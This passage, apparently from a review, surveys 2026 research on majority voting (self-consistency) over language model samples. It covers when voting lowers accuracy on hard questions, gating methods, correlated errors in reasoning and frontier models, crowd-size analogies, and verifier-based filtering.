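Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Hurts*, instead tried to decide whether to vote at all. They compared a single answer at temperature zero with a vote over five samples, using two models with about a billion parameters or fewer on two mathematics benchmarks. Depending on the model and benchmark, the single answer was right and the vote wrong on 3% to 10.5% of questions. A method that always chose the better of the two would therefore beat constant voting by that margin.

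Their practical gate uses the model's confidence in its first answer and, in one version, simple features of the question. It skipped 45% to 99% of the votes and kept about 98% of the accuracy of always voting, though the lower ends of the uncertainty ranges fall between 76% and 86%. It achieved none of the accuracy gain that a perfect gate would have provided.

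## What later studies found

Later studies confirm that voting makes language models less accurate on many individual hard questions. They have seldom found Chen and colleagues' more surprising result, that accuracy on a whole test set falls as votes are added.

### Harm to individual questions

Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, measured how often voting lowers accuracy. Two small models each answered all 198 GPQA Diamond questions 64 times. A question *backfires* if a vote over the 64 answers is less accurate than a single answer. Bahuguna used 47 questions to form hypotheses and registered the predictions before analyzing the other 151.

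| Model | Backfire, all 198 questions | Backfire, 151 test questions | Accuracy with one answer (all 198) | Accuracy with 64 votes (all 198) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.6% | 60.3% | 34.2% | 36.9% |
| Llama-3-8B | 65.7% | 65.6% | 27.3% | 31.3% |

Overall accuracy rose even though voting lowered accuracy on most questions, because the typical loss was smaller than the typical gain. If a model answers a question correctly 15% of the time, voting can lower its accuracy on that question by at most 15 points. If the correct answer makes up 40% of the samples and is still the most common, voting can add 60 points. On the 151 test questions, voting made Qwen worse on 91 and better on 46, but its overall accuracy barely changed (31.82% to 31.79%), so the average gain must have been about twice the average loss.

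The backfire rates are less striking than they seem. On the test questions, the 64-answer vote uses every stored answer, so its result on each question is either right or wrong. When it is wrong, the question counts as a backfire if even one of the 64 answers was correct. Qwen's vote was wrong on 103 test questions, and 91 of those had at least one correct answer. A high rate is almost guaranteed when a small model gets most of a set of four-option questions wrong, so the registered prediction of at least 33% was easy to meet. Llama's single-answer accuracy is also close to the 25% expected from guessing. A model whose vote is correct on 95% of questions could backfire on at most 5%.

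Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, also found that voting can lower accuracy on hard questions while raising it on average, this time in larger models. They reanalyzed public data in which three sizes of GPT-4.1 answered each question 50 times per run, and sorted the questions into five groups by difficulty. Voting helped on easy questions and was neutral or harmful on hard ones. In one of the hardest groups, where GPT-4.1 nano was right about 13% of the time, voting lowered accuracy by 9 points. In another, where GPT-4.1 mini was right about 5% of the time, voting lowered it by 5 points, to almost zero. Accuracy fell by 1 point in a third group, which could easily be chance. Voting still helped overall because easy questions outnumbered hard ones.

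Zhang and colleagues measured difficulty by the model's own accuracy on the same data, so it was almost inevitable that voting would do some harm in the hardest groups. Their result is more useful for showing how large that harm is. Even in the hardest groups, voting lowered accuracy by single-digit percentages.

### Why simple gates did not help

Bahuguna calculated that choosing the best number of answers for each question, with the correct answers known, would raise Qwen's accuracy to 48.6% and Llama's to 44.0%. These figures are somewhat inflated because Bahuguna used the same samples to choose the number and to measure the resulting accuracy. A more realistic ceiling is 10 to 14 points above the accuracy of a single answer.

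Two gates that work without knowing the correct answers achieved almost none of the gain beyond ordinary voting. The first took eight answers and returned the leading one if at least 75% agreed. Otherwise, it held the full vote. It scored 36.8% for Qwen and 31.2% for Llama, each about 0.1 points below the full vote, and used about 30 to 40% fewer samples.

The gate's design is part of the reason. When eight answers mostly agree, the full vote will nearly always choose the answer most of them gave, so the gate saves calls without changing the result. Agreement is also a poor guide to correctness on these questions. Among questions where at least 75% of Qwen's answers agreed, the leading answer was correct 52.5% of the time. For Llama the figure was 28.6%, slightly lower than in its low-agreement group. Bahuguna first attributed this to a general failure of confidence to track correctness,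 but later withdrew that explanation and now treats agreement's failure to track correctness as unexplained.

The second gate used token entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next pieces of text. It also came within 0.1 points of the full vote, but the cause is clearer here. Bahuguna averaged entropy over chains of reasoning about 600 tokens long, and only one of those tokens is the answer, so the average mostly reflects how predictable the wording of the reasoning is.

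Measuring confidence at the answer itself did not solve the problem. When one of Qwen's answers disagreed with the majority, the model typically still gave odds of hundreds of millions to one for its chosen letter over the next most likely option, apparently because the reasoning had already determined the answer by that point. Across different questions, high confidence was slightly more common among correct answers. But a vote has to choose between answers to the same question, and in that comparison confidence had no detectable link with correctness.

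Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested whether giving confident answers more weight improves on a plain vote. It did not significantly do so in any of 280 combinations of method, model and benchmark. Weighted and plain votes chose the same answer, or did equally well, in 98.5% of cases.

### Accuracy over a whole test set

As the number of votes grows, accuracy on a test set approaches the share of questions that are easy. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, call this limit the *modal ceiling* and contrast it with *coverage*, the chance that at least one sample is correct. If each sample is correct with probability p, coverage after n samples is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which rises toward 100% as n grows, for any p above zero. With enough samples, the correct answer to a hard question will therefore almost certainly appear at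 least once but still lose the vote.

Their measured curves for whole test sets level off above the starting point, although their title suggests harm. On GSM8K, Llama-3-8B reached 100% coverage, but its accuracy with voting levelled off at 87%. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, Llama-3.2-1B reached 88% coverage but only 45% accuracy with voting, which had nearly stopped improving by 64 samples. On more than half of the questions that voting got right, most samples were wrong but the wrong answers were scattered. Voting also improved accuracy in the GPT-4.1 data.

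| Source | Model | Test set | One answer | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bay and Yearick | Llama-3-8B | GSM8K | 77% | 87% |
| Bay and Yearick | Llama-3-70B | GSM8K | 93% | 97% |
| Bay and Yearick | Llama-3.2-1B | MATH-500 | 27% | 45% |
| Zhang and colleagues | GPT-4.1 | GPQA Diamond | 47.4% | 48.0% |
| Zhang and colleagues | GPT-4.1 | AIME (contest mathematics) | 12.3% | 16.7% |
| Zhang and colleagues | GPT-4.1 mini, step-by-step prompt | AIME | 37.5% | 44.2% |

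The GPT-4.1 rows compare only one answer with 50, so accuracy could have peaked in between. But in all eight combinations of model, prompt and test in that data, voting over 50 answers was more accurate than a single answer, by 0.6 to 6.7 points.

Brown and colleagues also found a plateau in an earlier study, *Large Language Monkeys* (2024). They drew up to 10,000 samples per problem and reported, in a passage that Bay and Yearick quote, that majority voting levels off beyond several hundred samples. The easy-and-hard explanation predicts a plateau in the long run, whether accuracy first rises or falls.

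Bahuguna's data provide the most direct test of that explanation outside the original paper. Qwen's accuracy varied far more from question to question than chance would produce, so the benchmark contained a mixture of easy and hard questions. Yet overall accuracy on the 151 test questions stayed within about half a point as votes were added, with no clear fall. This is consistent with the two-type model, in which a mixture alone is not enough to make accuracy change direction, but it suggests that the other conditions the model requires may not be met very often.

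Bahuguna also rebuilt Chen and colleagues' method of using a few samples to choose the number of calls, and at first reported that it beat a simple baseline. When Bahuguna repeated the test with 20 different random draws, the main result held in only 14, short of the 16 required. A revised version of the paper marks that result as unsupported.

Few studies have reported a clear fall in overall accuracy. Liu, who studies how such curves change direction, names two measured cases. One is the physics result of Chen and colleagues. The other is from Khan and colleagues (2024), who tested whether a model can judge between two answers after hearing from an adviser that may be arguing for the wrong one. Accuracy declined slightly as the number of GPT-4-Turbo judge votes increased. Persuasive advice could plausibly produce many questions on which the judge picks the wrong answer slightly more often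 than the right one, and such questions cause accuracy to fall after many votes.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still teaches the older rule that voting accuracy "improves monotonically" with the number of samples, with little gain after about 40. The rule fairly describes many measured curves, but it is not true in general.

### Reasoning models and stronger models

Models that reason at length before answering make fewer mistakes, but their wrong answers are more likely to match. Althoubi showed this with Qwen3, whose reasoning mode can be switched on or off without changing anything else about the model. The study took eight samples per question from two sizes of the model on five benchmarks, and measured the chance that two wrong answers to the same question would match. Reasoning raised that chance in all ten comparisons. On GPQA Diamond, for example, it rose from 65%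 to 77% for the smaller model.

Wrong answers that agree are harder to outvote, so reasoning should make voting less useful on the questions a model finds difficult. But reasoning also leaves fewer difficult questions, with the share on which fewer than half of the samples were correct falling from an average of 36.9% to 13.6%. Althoubi found that the two effects roughly cancel. On MATH-500, voting over eight samples instead of taking one raised accuracy by 1.1 points for reasoning models and 3.5 for the others, about a quarter of the possible improvement in both cases. Voting almost never gave a wrong answer to a question that the model mostly got right. Althoubi reports no overall fall in accuracy, though eight samples are too few to rule out a fall with more samples, and the models had at most 32 billion parameters.

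The best evidence on more capable models comes from finance. In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) gave GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 several versions of exam and calculation questions. They made the versions by rewording the question, reordering the options or adding irrelevant text. The models were wrong in 8.7% of cases. In 60% of those cases, the answers were highly consistent across versions, and in most of these the model gave the same wrong answer every time.

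The models saw altered questions instead of the same one repeatedly, so this is not a test of voting, but it does suggest why voting may matter less for strong models. A vote can change the result only when a model's answers differ, and consistency was low in only about one case in ten. If a model gives the same wrong answer every time, its accuracy on that question stays at zero however many votes are taken.

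Using several models helps only if they make different mistakes. *Do We Truly Need So Many Samples?* (Chen, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes ModelSwitch, which switches between models according to how consistent their answers are, and reports that it beats ordinary voting across seven datasets. In the finance study, however, GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 shared consistent errors 3.5 times as often as they would if their mistakes were independent, so a second model will often make the same error as the first.

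### Earlier work on group size

Galesic, Barkoczi and Katsikopoulos had already argued in *Smaller Crowds Outperform Larger Crowds and Individuals in Realistic Task Conditions* (2018) that a moderate number of votes can be best when people vote. In their account, a committee faces many tasks, most of them easy, but on a few surprising ones most members are wrong. Under majority rule, this mix can favor a moderately sized group, which is the same easy-and-hard explanation given for model calls. Chen and colleagues applied the idea to language models, added measurements, and gave a way to estimate the best number of calls.

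*Decision Accuracy in Complex Environments Is Often Maximized by Small Group Sizes* (Kao and Couzin, 2014) reached a similar conclusion about animal groups, but explained it by shared information. Suppose every animal can see the same landmark, which points the right way 70% of the time. Each animal follows the landmark with probability 0.6, and otherwise relies on a separate cue of its own, which is right 80% of the time. A very large group always goes where the landmark points, so it is right 70% of the time. In a small group, the animals using their own cues sometimes outvote those following a misleading landmark.

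The arithmetic is the same as in the two-type model. When the landmark is right, each animal is right with probability 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.92. When it is wrong, the probability is 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. Here, cases are "easy" when the shared cue helps and "hard" when it misleads. Group accuracy is 74.0% for one animal, 76.0% for three and 75.4% for five, and then falls toward 70% as the group grows.

For repeated calls to one model, question difficulty explains shared successes and errors better than dependence between the calls does. Bay and Yearick compared five separate sampling sessions and found almost no dependence between calls once they accounted for the question. Without that adjustment, two calls on the same question tended to be right or wrong together across the whole test set, with a correlation of about 0.40, because both faced the same difficulty.

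Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied ten different models acting as judges and found an average correlation of 0.21 between their errors. By the standard formula, ten such judges provide as much information as about 3.5 independent ones (10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21)). The correlation limits how much adding judges can help, but it does not show whether accuracy would fall. They also found that the best voting method depends on the pattern of shared errors.

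### When a checker removes the fall

A perfect checker accepts every correct answer and rejects every wrong one. A system that uses one needs only one correct sample, so its accuracy equals coverage and can't fall as samples are added. On the AVeriTeC claim about late ballots, where 34% of single calls were right and a vote over unlimited calls was always wrong, five calls with a perfect checker would be right 1 − 0.66⁵ = 87.5% of the time. The system would still fail on questions that the model never answers correctly.

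Few tasks have such a checker. Bay and Yearick list proofs that a proof assistant can verify, numerical problems with known answers, and code with a test suite, though wrong code can pass an incomplete suite.

An imperfect checker can still be good enough for Filter-Vote. Suppose it accepts a correct answer with probability s and a particular wrong answer with probability f. If the correct answer has share p of the calls and the wrong one has share q, the correct answer wins in the long run when

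p · s > q · f

and the same holds for every other wrong answer. In other words, the checker must favor the correct answer by more than the model favors the wrong one. For the ballots claim, the leading wrong verdict had 56% of calls, so s must be more than 56/34, or 1.65, times f. A checker that accepts 80% of correct verdicts would have to accept fewer than 49% of those wrong ones. If every question in a test set meets this condition, accuracy tends to 100%, although it need not rise at every step.

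The vote after the check matters as well. Suppose a checker accepts 80% of correct verdicts on the ballots claim and 10% of wrong ones. The first accepted verdict would be right about 80% of the time, however many calls the system could make. The accuracy of a vote among the accepted verdicts would approach 100% as the number of calls grew, because correct verdicts would outnumber wrong ones by about four to one.

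The condition is hardest to meet where it is most needed, because a language model used as a checker may accept the same wrong answer every time. Then f is close to 1, and more samples only repeat the error.

Davis and colleagues, including several members of the original team, took up this problem in *Networks of Networks* (2024). They studied systems that generate several answers and use a model to choose among them, and found the largest gains where checking is easier than answering. On factoring the product of two three-digit primes, accuracy rose from 3.7% to 36.6%, since multiplying two factors is much easier than finding them. On MMLU, the gains were concentrated in subjects such as mathematics and formal logic, and there were none in subjects such as geography, where checking a fact usually requires knowing it.

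A checker can also introduce errors by rejecting a correct majority answer. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) counts these errors separately from the mistakes that a check corrects, in tests of three reasoning models on competition mathematics. When the results of running programs determined whether to replace the majority answer, settings with similar overall gains differed in how many correct answers they replaced with wrong ones. Using a second model to overrule the first could improve a weaker model's results, but the comparisons did not show that this was better than using the more accurate model alone.
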